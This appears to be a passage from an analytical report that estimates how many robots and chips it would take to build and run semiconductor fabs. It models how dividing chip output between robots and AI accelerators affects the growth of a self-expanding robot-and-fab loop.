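Running a fab takes fewer people than building one. NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, a US government summary of the project, lists about 6,000 manufacturing jobs for three fabs, or about 2,000 per fab. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US* reports that the first fab employs 3,000, presumably because its managers and trainers will also serve the later fabs. NIST's *Intel Corporation (Ohio)* lists 1,500 manufacturing jobs for one fab. Samsung expects to create 1,800 jobs at its site in Taylor, Texas, within a decade, while The Investor reports a plan for around 1,500.

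Construction figures are harder to compare, because some count everyone who works on a project at any point. Counted that way, TSMC's three Arizona fabs account for more than 20,000 construction jobs, but the Taipei Times (2023) reported 12,000 workers on the site at one time. The number on site at one time is a better guide to how many robots a builder would need, since the same robot could help with the foundations and later install pipes. An article by a director at the construction company Skanska, published by the industry association SEMI, puts a large fab project at around 10,000 workers a day.

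The table combines these figures with those in JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio*. The last two columns were calculated for this reference.

| Site | People running it | People building it | Robots, one per worker | Robots, one per three workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, three fabs | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Samsung Taylor | 1,800 | 8,900 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Intel Ohio, two fabs | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 |

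Samsung's construction figure is the number of direct jobs in 2024. NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)* gives higher totals of 3,500 manufacturing jobs and 12,000 construction jobs, but these also cover a research fab and an expansion in Austin. The Ohio figures are still plans. WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reports that Intel aims to complete the first fab by 2031.

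Adding the builders to the operators overstates the number of robots needed, because most builders leave before the fab reaches full production. A robot crew could move to the next site, or some of the robots could stay to run the fab.

### Replacing workers with robots

The assumption of one robot for three workers is based on fabs running day and night while each employee works one shift. Thomas Morgenstern, head of manufacturing at the European chip maker STMicroelectronics, told Nathan Vifflin of Reuters that "one humanoid can replace three out of four shifts". A construction site would have to work around the clock to get the same benefit, and it would still have to wait for concrete to set.

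Robots can't yet do most of these jobs. Morgenstern showed a video of the company's first humanoid putting a carrier of wafers into a machine, and he expects more than a hundred humanoids in its plants within a couple of years. Newer fabs already move wafers automatically, so much of the remaining manual work is maintenance. Samsung has set up a team to develop fab robots, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be its first target. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that the three memory makers are working on common charging standards for mobile robots and eventually aim to have unmanned fabs.

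According to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026), the contract chip maker GlobalFoundries has used two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to complete more than 90,000 inspections beneath the clean room at its Singapore plant since April. The company will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027.

A finished fab would probably need fewer than one robot per worker, since many of its employees are engineers and AI software could do part of their work without a robot body.

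Working hours provide another check on the construction figures. Semiconductor Digest quotes Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, as saying that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. He puts the time from design to the first wafers at about 20 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. A robot running 80% of the time would work about 7,000 hours a year. If each robot worked as fast as a person, we calculate that 2,600 to 3,400 of them could do the work in 20 months, or 1,400 to 1,800 in 38 months. The busiest months would need more, because few people are on site during the design stage.

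Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) gives a much lower figure, a little over 15 million hours for two fabs. That looks too low for Ohio, where JobsOhio reports that workers had already put in more than 10 million hours by the time they installed the first fab's first major structural truss in October 2026.

On either estimate, 10,000 robots would be an ample crew for one fab. They could still be very useful. The Skanska director calls skilled labour the biggest constraint on fab construction, ahead of money and technology, and says electricians are especially scarce because data centres are hiring them too. But Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience, which a builder can't get just by adding workers.

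### Chip payback time

The chip payback time is how long a new fab must run to replace the chips in the robots that built it. It resembles the energy payback time of a solar panel, which is how long the panel takes to generate the energy that went into making it. For the main processors:

chip payback time = robots ÷ processors per wafer ÷ wafers made per hour

A wafer yields about 115 working processors of 400 mm², as calculated earlier, so the 10,000 robots that build and run the fab need 87 wafers. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month produces about 68 an hour, so it would make that many in 1.3 hours.

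A smaller fab takes slightly longer to make the chips its robots need. Parameter's *Samsung to move 1000 staff to new Texas chip hub* gives an expected output of 16,000 to 17,000 wafers a month for Samsung's Taylor fab. With one robot for each worker in the table, that fab would make enough chips for its robots in about four hours.

The robots' memory takes more wafers than their processors. Ten thousand robots with 144 GB each would need about 0.003% of 2026 DRAM demand, or 15 minutes' worth. This report assumes each DRAM wafer holds 20,000 gigabits of working memory, so the robots would need about 580 wafers. A DRAM fab, which is the fair comparison for memory, would make them in a little over eight hours at 50,000 wafers a month.

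Based on the earlier estimates, the chips for motor drives and encoders add about 250 mature-node wafers. The total is then roughly 900 wafers, which a fab of this size could make in about 13 hours if it could make every type of chip.

These times only measure how much output the robots use. The robots that build a fab need their chips years before it produces any, so existing fabs have to supply the chips for the first crews.

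The robots' price would be more noticeable than the number of chips they need. Ten thousand robots at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion, about 5% of the $20 billion or more that Blaschitz gives as the cost of a large fab. At $10,000 each, the share would be about 0.5%.

### Widening the boundary

Most of the work behind a fab happens off-site. Blaschitz says the facility itself accounts for only $4–6 billion of the cost. Most of the rest pays for equipment, which other companies' employees design and build. Samsung similarly expects to spend $11 billion of its initial $17 billion investment in Taylor on machinery. To expand chip production without human labour, robots would also have to make lithography machines, purify chemicals, run power plants and produce steel and cement.

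Including the nearest suppliers roughly doubles the number of workers. JobsOhio lists 10,000 indirect and support jobs in addition to the 10,000 in construction and at Intel. Samsung counts 9,768 indirect construction jobs in addition to its 8,868 direct ones. Wccftech's *TSMC Continues To Fight Criticism For Bringing Foreign Workers* describes an older plan for Arizona with 10,000 workers at full operation, only 4,500 of them TSMC employees.

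The next table, calculated for this reference, extends the boundary further. It assumes one robot per worker, with one 400 mm² processor and 144 GB of memory in each robot.

| Work that robots take over | Robots | Processor wafers | Share of 2026 DRAM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running two fabs in Ohio | 10,000 | 87 | 0.003% |
| The same, with indirect and support jobs | 20,000 | 170 | 0.006% |
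| All jobs at TSMC | 100,000 | 870 | 0.03% |
| The extra skilled jobs the chip industry needs by 2030 | 1 million | 8,700 | 0.3% |
| The chip industry and its suppliers of equipment, materials, power and construction | 3 million | 26,000 | 0.9% |
| All industrial jobs in the world | 800 million | 7 million | 230% |

The TSMC figure comes from TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, which reports that the workforce should pass 100,000 by the end of 2026. The million extra jobs are a Deloitte estimate cited in a sponsored Manufacturing Dive article. The last two rows are rough assumptions.

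The assumption of three million is meant to cover everything the loop needs, and it can be checked against the cost of a fab. Nearly all of the $20 billion eventually pays for someone's work, whether at the site or at a supplier's supplier. If a year of work costs $50,000 on average, the fab takes 400,000 worker-years. If each robot replaced one worker and lasted three years, the job would take about 133,000 robots. Their processors would use about 1,160 wafers, or 17 hours of the new fab's output. So the payback time stays under a day even when it includes the whole supply chain behind the fab.

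Semiconductor Digest cites a SEMI forecast that the industry would start building 18 fabs in 2025. If all of them cost $20 billion, which is too high for some, their supply chains would use up about 2.4 million robots a year. Three million therefore seems about the right order of magnitude, although lower wages or a faster building programme would raise it. This estimate leaves out the suppliers' work once the fabs are running, such as making chemicals and generating electricity. Even three times as many robots would need DRAM equal to less than 3% of 2026 demand.

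The count should also include the robots needed to build and run the factories that make robots. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, building and running enough factories to make ten million humanoids a year would take up to 160,000 people. If robots replaced these people one for one, the factories could make all the robots needed in less than six days. Making the parts would take additional robots.

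Robots' demand for chips becomes large between the last two rows of the table, passing 10% of 2026 DRAM demand at about 34 million robots. That is more than ten times the number assumed for the chip industry and its suppliers. Replacing all 800 million industrial workers over ten years would take 80 million robots a year and 23% of 2026 DRAM demand, or about 8% if each robot replaced three workers. Most of those robots would make cars, houses and clothes, and very few would have anything to do with fabs. The robot-and-fab loop could therefore grow much larger before its own robots took many chips from AI, but robots in the rest of the economy might take a lot.

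### Worn-out, slow and careless robots

Robots on a building site might not last long. If they lasted three years, keeping 10,000 of them in service would take about 29 processor wafers a year. Even if each robot lasted only five days, replacements would use 1% of the output of a fab making 50,000 wafers a month.

Early robots may also be slow. If each job needed five of them, the crew would grow to 50,000 and the payback time for processors would rise to a little over six hours. A builder would probably run out of space before chips, since 50,000 robots would be several times the number of workers who now crowd the largest sites.

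Robot errors could lose a fab far more wafers than it takes to make the robots' chips. Spot's success rate in Singapore is 99%, which still implies around 900 failed inspections. A robot can repeat a failed inspection, but fitting the wrong seal in a process tool could stop production or ruin wafers. If robot errors reduced output by 1%, a fab making 50,000 wafers a month would lose 500 a month, almost six times as many as it takes to make processors for the entire crew. A fab owner would have good reason to keep human technicians until robots were at least as reliable.

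### Computing outside the robots

Running the robots' models in data centres could easily take more chips than the robots have inside them. The most demanding case measured earlier, with a planner and a fast control model both running remotely, needed about one accelerator for every three robots, or roughly 3,300 for 10,000 robots. If these were Nvidia Rubins, making them and their supporting processors and networking chips would take about 520 wafers, six times as many as the robots' own processors. Their memory would take about four times as much DRAM capacity as the robots' memory.

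The fab would still need only about nine hours to make enough chips to replace all the processors. The time is probably shorter, because the measurements used older, slower accelerators than Rubin. The same accelerators could also serve another crew once the fab was finished.

Data-centre computing matters much more at the wider boundary. The table below, calculated for this reference, shows what three million robots would need, including their own chips. It uses the higher estimate of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, about 2 million wafers a year.

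| Rubin accelerators per robot | Share of a year's 3 nm capacity | Share of 2026 DRAM demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.9% |
| One for every three robots | 9% | about 5% |
| One for every robot | 25% | about 12% |
| Ten for every robot | 240% | about 110% |

Only this objection could overturn the result. If each robot needed ten accelerators, staffing the chip industry and its suppliers with robots would use more than a year's supply of both kinds of chip. Ten accelerators would be excessive for controlling a robot today, but planning and checking a difficult repair could take much more computing than the household-style tasks in current tests. But hundreds of robots doing routine work could share one accelerator. The accelerators would also last several years, so their owners wouldn't have to buy them all at once.

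### One missing part

A missing gate driver or encoder could idle a robot regardless of these totals, just as a lack of cheap chips stopped Honda's plants during the Nexperia dispute.

Fab owners are better placed than most buyers to prevent this. Samsung makes both memory and leading-edge processors, so it could set aside a few hundred of its own wafers for its robots. A complete spare set of the cheaper chips for 10,000 robots would cost about $5 million by Infineon's estimate, a tiny fraction of the cost of a fab.

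Gearboxes would be harder to stockpile than processors. TweakTown counts 24 TSMC factories under construction. Giving each one 10,000 robots would take 240,000, nearly five times the number of humanoids Counterpoint expects the industry to ship in 2026. Making their processors would take only about 0.1% of TSMC's yearly 3 nm capacity, but the robots would use almost half the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that limit humanoid production.

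## Growth models that divide chips between robots and AI

The robots that build one fab use very few chips, but the robot-and-fab loop repeats, and small differences in each round compound. Growth models can show how fast the loop might run and how much it would slow if each robot needed more chips. The published models covered here don't split chip output between robots and accelerators, so this report presents its own model below that does.

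### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, use "industrial explosion" to mean a loop in which automated industry builds more automated industry. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labour, and eventually machines build products with atomic precision.

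Forethought estimates that physical output would rise roughly tenfold in the phase when AI directs human labour. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average, and AI could bring most people closer to that level by telling them what to do. The rest of the gain would come from better-run firms and from office workers moving into manual jobs. Tenfold seems optimistic, since many office workers might prefer unemployment to manual work. This phase would need no robots, so all of its demand for advanced chips would be for AI.

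Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year once they can do all the physical work, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. It reaches this figure in two ways. It calculates how long a robot takes to earn the cost of building another. For example, a $50,000 robot that works 7,000 hours a year and earns $10 an hour after running costs would pay for itself in about nine months. It also treats all the world's machines, buildings and equipment as a single stock of capital, and calculates how long a dollar of it takes to produce a dollar of new value. The stock would double in that time if all of that value went into mines and factories. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the planning and engineering.

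Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the same workforce builds twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and Forethought gives a range of one to five doublings for robots. By a calculation made for this reference, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years, and the next doubling would take six or seven weeks. Forethought looks to biology for a limit, noting that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

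Measuring capital in dollars hides shortages of particular parts, because a dollar's worth of car plant counts the same as a dollar's worth of chip fab, even though a car plant can't make processors. If the explosion starts with ten million robots, each with 144 GB of memory, the ninth doubling would add 2.6 billion robots in three months. We calculate that DRAM makers would have to produce about 30 times as fast as in 2026 to supply them. Forethought's estimate therefore holds for robots only if chip production grows about as fast as everything else.

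### Other growth models

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes the feedback to AI, in which more power and chip production would allow more computing for training and running models. It forecasts a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

Economists' models give similar reasons for fast growth, but they usually combine the two uses of chips. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), physical capital includes both machines and computers. If AI automates all production, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing and robots. If people must still do some of the work, that work becomes the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), investment in computing automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing. The model also includes energy limits and the difficulty of investing very quickly.

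*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical from cognitive work. It assumes that physical tasks need far more computing, so cognitive work is automated after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The order is plausible, but the dates are not a useful forecast. The model starts with 10²² calculations a year for all the world's AI hardware, about a third of what a single H100 can do, and assumes that computing grows by only 22% a year.

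### Lithography machines may run out first

A robot workforce can't expand leading-edge chip production without more of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects these machines to be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. He thinks it will reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expand aggressively.

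Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, works out how much AI hardware that allows. One gigawatt of Rubin accelerators needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. With the other wafers included, a gigawatt takes about 2 million EUV passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so making a gigawatt of accelerators in a year would take about three and a half machines. The world should have about 700 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 200 GW a year if they made only AI chips.

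The first robots would use little of this capacity, according to the same figures. Ten million robots need 87,000 wafers for their processors and about 580,000 for their memory. If each DRAM wafer needs about five EUV passes, as Patel's totals imply, the robots would occupy about eight machines, or 1% of the 2030 total. A hundred million robots a year would occupy about 80 machines, and a billion would need more than 700.

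Sceptics also point to steps that extra workers can't speed up much. ASML assembles each machine, takes it apart, ships it on several planes and rebuilds it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. Engineers raise yields by running real wafers and studying the defects, and each wafer takes months to finish. Most of the manual work left in new fabs is maintenance. One fab engineer therefore guesses that even if capable humanoids appeared tomorrow, they would raise the growth of leading-edge capacity only from 14% a year to 17% or 18% over the next two or three years.

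That is a reasonable guess for two or three years, but less convincing over a decade. Patel says that ASML and its suppliers have not tried to expand massively because they remember past busts and don't expect demand for 200 GW of AI chips a year. Three and a half of ASML's machines cost about $1.2 billion and make the chips for a $50 billion data centre, so AI companies could pay ASML far more to expand, or pay in advance. But the money would take time to have an effect. Zeiss, which makes the optics, probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all highly specialised.

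Robots would help with this problem only if they or the AI directing them could learn such specialised skills. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that replacing a fab's workers would make it run much faster, and suspects the real bottleneck is unwritten expertise. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, replies that the main gain would come from building more fabs, and that companies will train AI on this expertise because doing so is profitable. She thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to maintain and expand its own industry without people within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% even within twenty years.

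AI may also get more output from existing machines. ASML has used AI for more than a decade to correct chip patterns for distortions from printing, and also uses it to control processes inside the machines (ASML 2026). Patel's estimate of 200 GW leaves out future gains in machine speed, so it is probably somewhat low.

If lithography does limit the growth of chip output, using more chips in robots would leave fewer for accelerators but would not slow that growth, unless the accelerators or robots were helping to make lithography machines. On Patel's figures, the number of EUV machines would grow by about 20% a year however the chips were divided.

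### A model with two uses for chips

The next calculation sets lithography aside to isolate the effect of the split. Let C be the wafer area that fabs produce in a year, R the number of robots in service and A the number of accelerators. A share s of the output goes to robots and the rest to accelerators. Each robot uses c_r of wafer area and each accelerator c_a. Robots do the physical work of expanding fabs, while accelerators do the design, planning and control. Together they add capacity at the rate:

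dC/dt = k·R^α·A^(1−α)

Here k is their overall productivity, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly expansion depends on robots. With α = 0.2, for example, 10% more robots would speed up expansion by about 2%. If a share δ of robots and accelerators wears out each year, their numbers change as follows:

dR/dt = sC/c_r − δR

dA/dt = (1−s)C/c_a − δA

In steady growth, output, robots and accelerators all grow at the same rate, g. The equation for robots then gives R = sC ÷ [c_r(g+δ)], and the equation for accelerators gives A = (1−s)C ÷ [c_a(g+δ)]. Putting both into the equation for capacity and dividing by C gives:

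g(g+δ) = k(s/c_r)^α((1−s)/c_a)^(1−α)

The best share s of wafer area for robots maximizes s^α(1−s)^(1−α). The logarithm of this expression is α ln s + (1−α) ln(1−s), and its slope, α/s − (1−α)/(1−s), is zero when s = α. If α is 0.2, robots should get 20% of the wafer area. If each robot needs more chips, it is best to build fewer robots and keep the accelerators' share the same.

The table shows how much slower the loop would grow if robots needed more chips or got the wrong share, assuming that wear is slow compared with growth.

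| Change | Slower by, if α = 0.2 | Slower by, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot needs twice the wafer area | 7% | 16% |
| Each robot needs ten times the wafer area | 21% | 44% |
| Robots get 1% of output | 19% | 55% |
| Robots get 5% of output | 7% | 34% |
| Robots get 20% of output | 0% (best split) | 11% |
| Robots get 50% of output | 9% | 0% (best split) |

The loop's growth rate is not very sensitive to the number of chips per robot, for two reasons. Robots are only one of the two inputs, and accelerators can partly replace them. Growth also depends on roughly the square root of the right-hand side, because chips must be built into robots before those robots can make more chips. Needing more chips per robot slows growth more when hardware wears out quickly. If the wear rate equals the growth rate, doubling the chips per robot slows growth by 9% with α = 0.2 and by 21% with α = 0.5.

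The square root also makes growth accelerate more slowly than in Forethought's estimate. If robots and accelerators both needed half as much wafer area, this loop would grow only 41% faster. Its growth rate would double only if they also became twice as good at expanding fabs.

Nobody has measured α, and it will probably change as robots improve. People do almost all the physical work in 2026, so robots' tiny share of chips does little to hold back the loop. The figures in the table apply only once robots do most of that work.

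### When AI cannot stand in for robots

The model assumes that accelerators can replace robots to some extent. That's partly true, since better planning can save labour on a building site, but no amount of planning will install a pipe. At the other extreme, every unit of expansion needs a fixed number of robots, a, and a fixed number of accelerators, b. The scarcer of the two then sets the pace. With the ideal split, the growth equation becomes:

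g(g+δ) = k ÷ (a·c_r + b·c_a)

The ideal share for robots is now a·c_r ÷ (a·c_r + b·c_a), which depends on how many robots the work requires. The earlier count for the chip industry and its suppliers was about 1% of 3 nm and DRAM output. If 1% is the ideal share, doubling the chips per robot slows growth by only 0.5%, because it adds 1% to the chips needed for each unit of expansion.

But giving robots the wrong share can slow growth much more. If robots get 0.5% of chip output when they need 1%, half of the accelerators meant for expansion sit idle, and growth falls by 29%. If robots get 2%, the supply of chips for accelerators falls by about 1%, and growth falls by only 0.5%. In such a loop, it is therefore safer to make too many robots than too few. This depends on robots needing a small share of chips. If they needed half, an error in either direction would slow growth a lot.

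### How long it takes to build a fab

A long construction time doesn't by itself prevent fast growth. If fabs took three years to build, output could still double every year as long as builders started enough fabs for eight times today's output. They would have to do this with today's robots, though, and most of those robots would be nearly worn out by the time the new fabs produced chips.

In the model, the fabs that open today depend on the smaller workforce of L years ago, where L is the lead time, so the right-hand side of the growth equation is multiplied by e^(−gL). With little wear, a loop that would double every year with no lead time takes two years to double with a lead time of four years. Doubling the chips per robot then slows the loop by 4% with α = 0.2 and 10% with α = 0.5. These slowdowns are smaller than with no lead time because more of each cycle is spent waiting for fabs.

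The earlier estimate was that building a $20 billion fab takes 400,000 worker-years, including all its suppliers' work. If that fab makes 600,000 wafers a year and robots replace workers one for one, each robot-year adds capacity for 1.5 wafers a year. The table applies these rough figures for a real loop to the fixed-proportions version of the model. It also assumes that all hardware lasts three years, that a DRAM wafer takes as much work as a processor wafer, and that all the chips go back into the loop.

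| Rubins per robot | Wafers per robot, including its Rubins | Doubling time, no lead time | Doubling time, three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 2 months | 9 months |
| One for every three robots | 0.37 | 4 months | 13 months |
| One | 0.98 | 8 months | 18 months |
| Ten | 9.2 | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |

These times are too short to be forecasts because they leave out the labour needed to run the fabs and make the robots' bodies, which would slow the loop. They are useful mainly for comparison. With a three-year lead time, raising the number of wafers per robot more than fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.37, adds four or five months to the doubling time. A stock of lithography machines that grows by 20% a year takes 3.8 years to double, so chips would slow the loop as much as lithography only if each robot needed about ten Rubins.

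The share of chips that stays in the loop matters more. If AI research, consumer products and robots in other industries used 90% of chip output, a loop with one Rubin for every three robots would take about 2.5 years to double instead of 13 months. A fab builder's robots would compete for chips mostly with these other uses.

### What a wafer earns in each use

Chip makers sell to whoever pays most, so what a wafer earns in each use shows whether the market would shift chips towards robots or AI. Accelerator rents rose sharply in the year to November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200, a data-centre Blackwell chip, and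 $10.85 for the newer B300.

The B200 is a good comparison because both it and Thor are probably 4 nm chips. On the earlier assumptions about yield, one wafer makes either about 20 B200s, which would together earn $190 an hour at that price, or processors for 115 robots. Data centres would therefore lose about $1.70 an hour in rent for each robot. The table gives the same calculation for memory, and for Rubins at the rent of $10–13 billion per gigawatt-year given in Patel's March interview.

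| Scarce wafer | Robots it supplies | Rent as accelerators, per hour | Lost rent per robot, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm, used for B200s | 115 | $190 | $1.70 |
| DRAM, used for B200s | 17 | $41 | $2.40 |
| 3 nm, used for Rubins | 115 | $21–27 | $0.18–0.23 |
| DRAM, used for Rubins | 17 | $7–9 | $0.39–0.50 |

The Rubin figures are much lower mainly because they use a price from early in the year for large, long contracts. They also include the 3 nm wafers for supporting chips. The November price is an implied market rate, and a large customer would probably pay less, so the highest figure in the table, $2.40 an hour, is a demanding test for robots. That figure also counts all the rent as lost, without subtracting what data centres would save on electricity and buildings if they had fewer accelerators.

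A robot that works 80% of the time has to earn $3 per working hour to make up $2.40 for every hour of the day. It also has to earn back its purchase price, which over three years comes to about $4.80 per working hour for a $100,000 robot and $0.50 for a $10,000 one. Robot operators would therefore outbid data centres for chips if the expensive robot's work were worth about $8 an hour, or the cheap one's about $3.50. Repairs and electricity would raise both figures. Remote computing would add roughly $0.80 if three robots shared an accelerator at the March price of an H100.

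Eight dollars an hour is far less than an electrician earns on an American fab site, but a robot's speed matters as much as the wage it replaces. For work that pays $30 an hour, the expensive robot would have to work at more than a quarter of human speed. At a fifth of human speed, its work would be worth $6 an hour, and the chips would go to data centres.

Better AI could also raise the amount robots must earn to justify their chips. Suppose a B200 could do expert work worth $100 an hour all day. The memory in one robot would then cost data centres $25 an hour in lost rent, and the robot would have to earn about $31 per working hour to cover that. Ordinary factory work wouldn't pay enough, but helping to finish a fab months early might. Robots seem most likely to get chips if they become good at manual work before AI can do large amounts of expert work, or if so many accelerators are in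 service that rents fall. Forethought expects cognitive work to be automated first, so competition for chips could be toughest just as robots become useful.

Market prices also don't guarantee the split of chips between robots and AI that is best for the loop. A company that makes dishwashing robots can pay as much for a processor as one that makes fab-building robots, and a chatbot company can outbid both. Fab builders would get enough robots only if they could use the future value of their fabs' chips to fund the purchases, perhaps through advance orders from AI companies.

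### How competition could slow the loop

Building robots could leave fewer accelerators for AI research, which would delay better chip designs and better software for the robots. At ten million robots a year, this loss looks small. They would displace up to 750,000 Rubins, or about 2 GW of the 200 GW that Patel thinks lithography could support in 2030. He suggests reducing the loss further by running the robots' planning in the cloud, which would send each robot new instructions one to ten times a second.

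A worse delay could occur if robots wait for parts while accelerators sit idle, as in the fixed-proportions case. The chips for a fab builder's robots are such a small share of output that the builder can guard against this by ordering more than it seems to need and keeping the extras in stock.

Chip makers could also build fabs for the wrong product. If robot output doubles every year while chip output grows by 20%, as in the earlier projection, robots' share of chips rises 4.6 times in three years. A fab planned around today's mix and opened three years later would have less than a quarter of the capacity that robots needed. A company could just as easily build too many lines for robot chips and have too few customers for them, because robots may take longer than expected to become useful.

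Such mistakes are easier to correct on lines that can switch products, as DRAM lines can. Processor lines could switch too if robot makers designed their chips for nodes that accelerators also use, but robot makers would then have to outbid AI companies for every wafer. They could avoid that competition by using an older node, but the processor would need more electricity for the same work and drain the robot's battery sooner.
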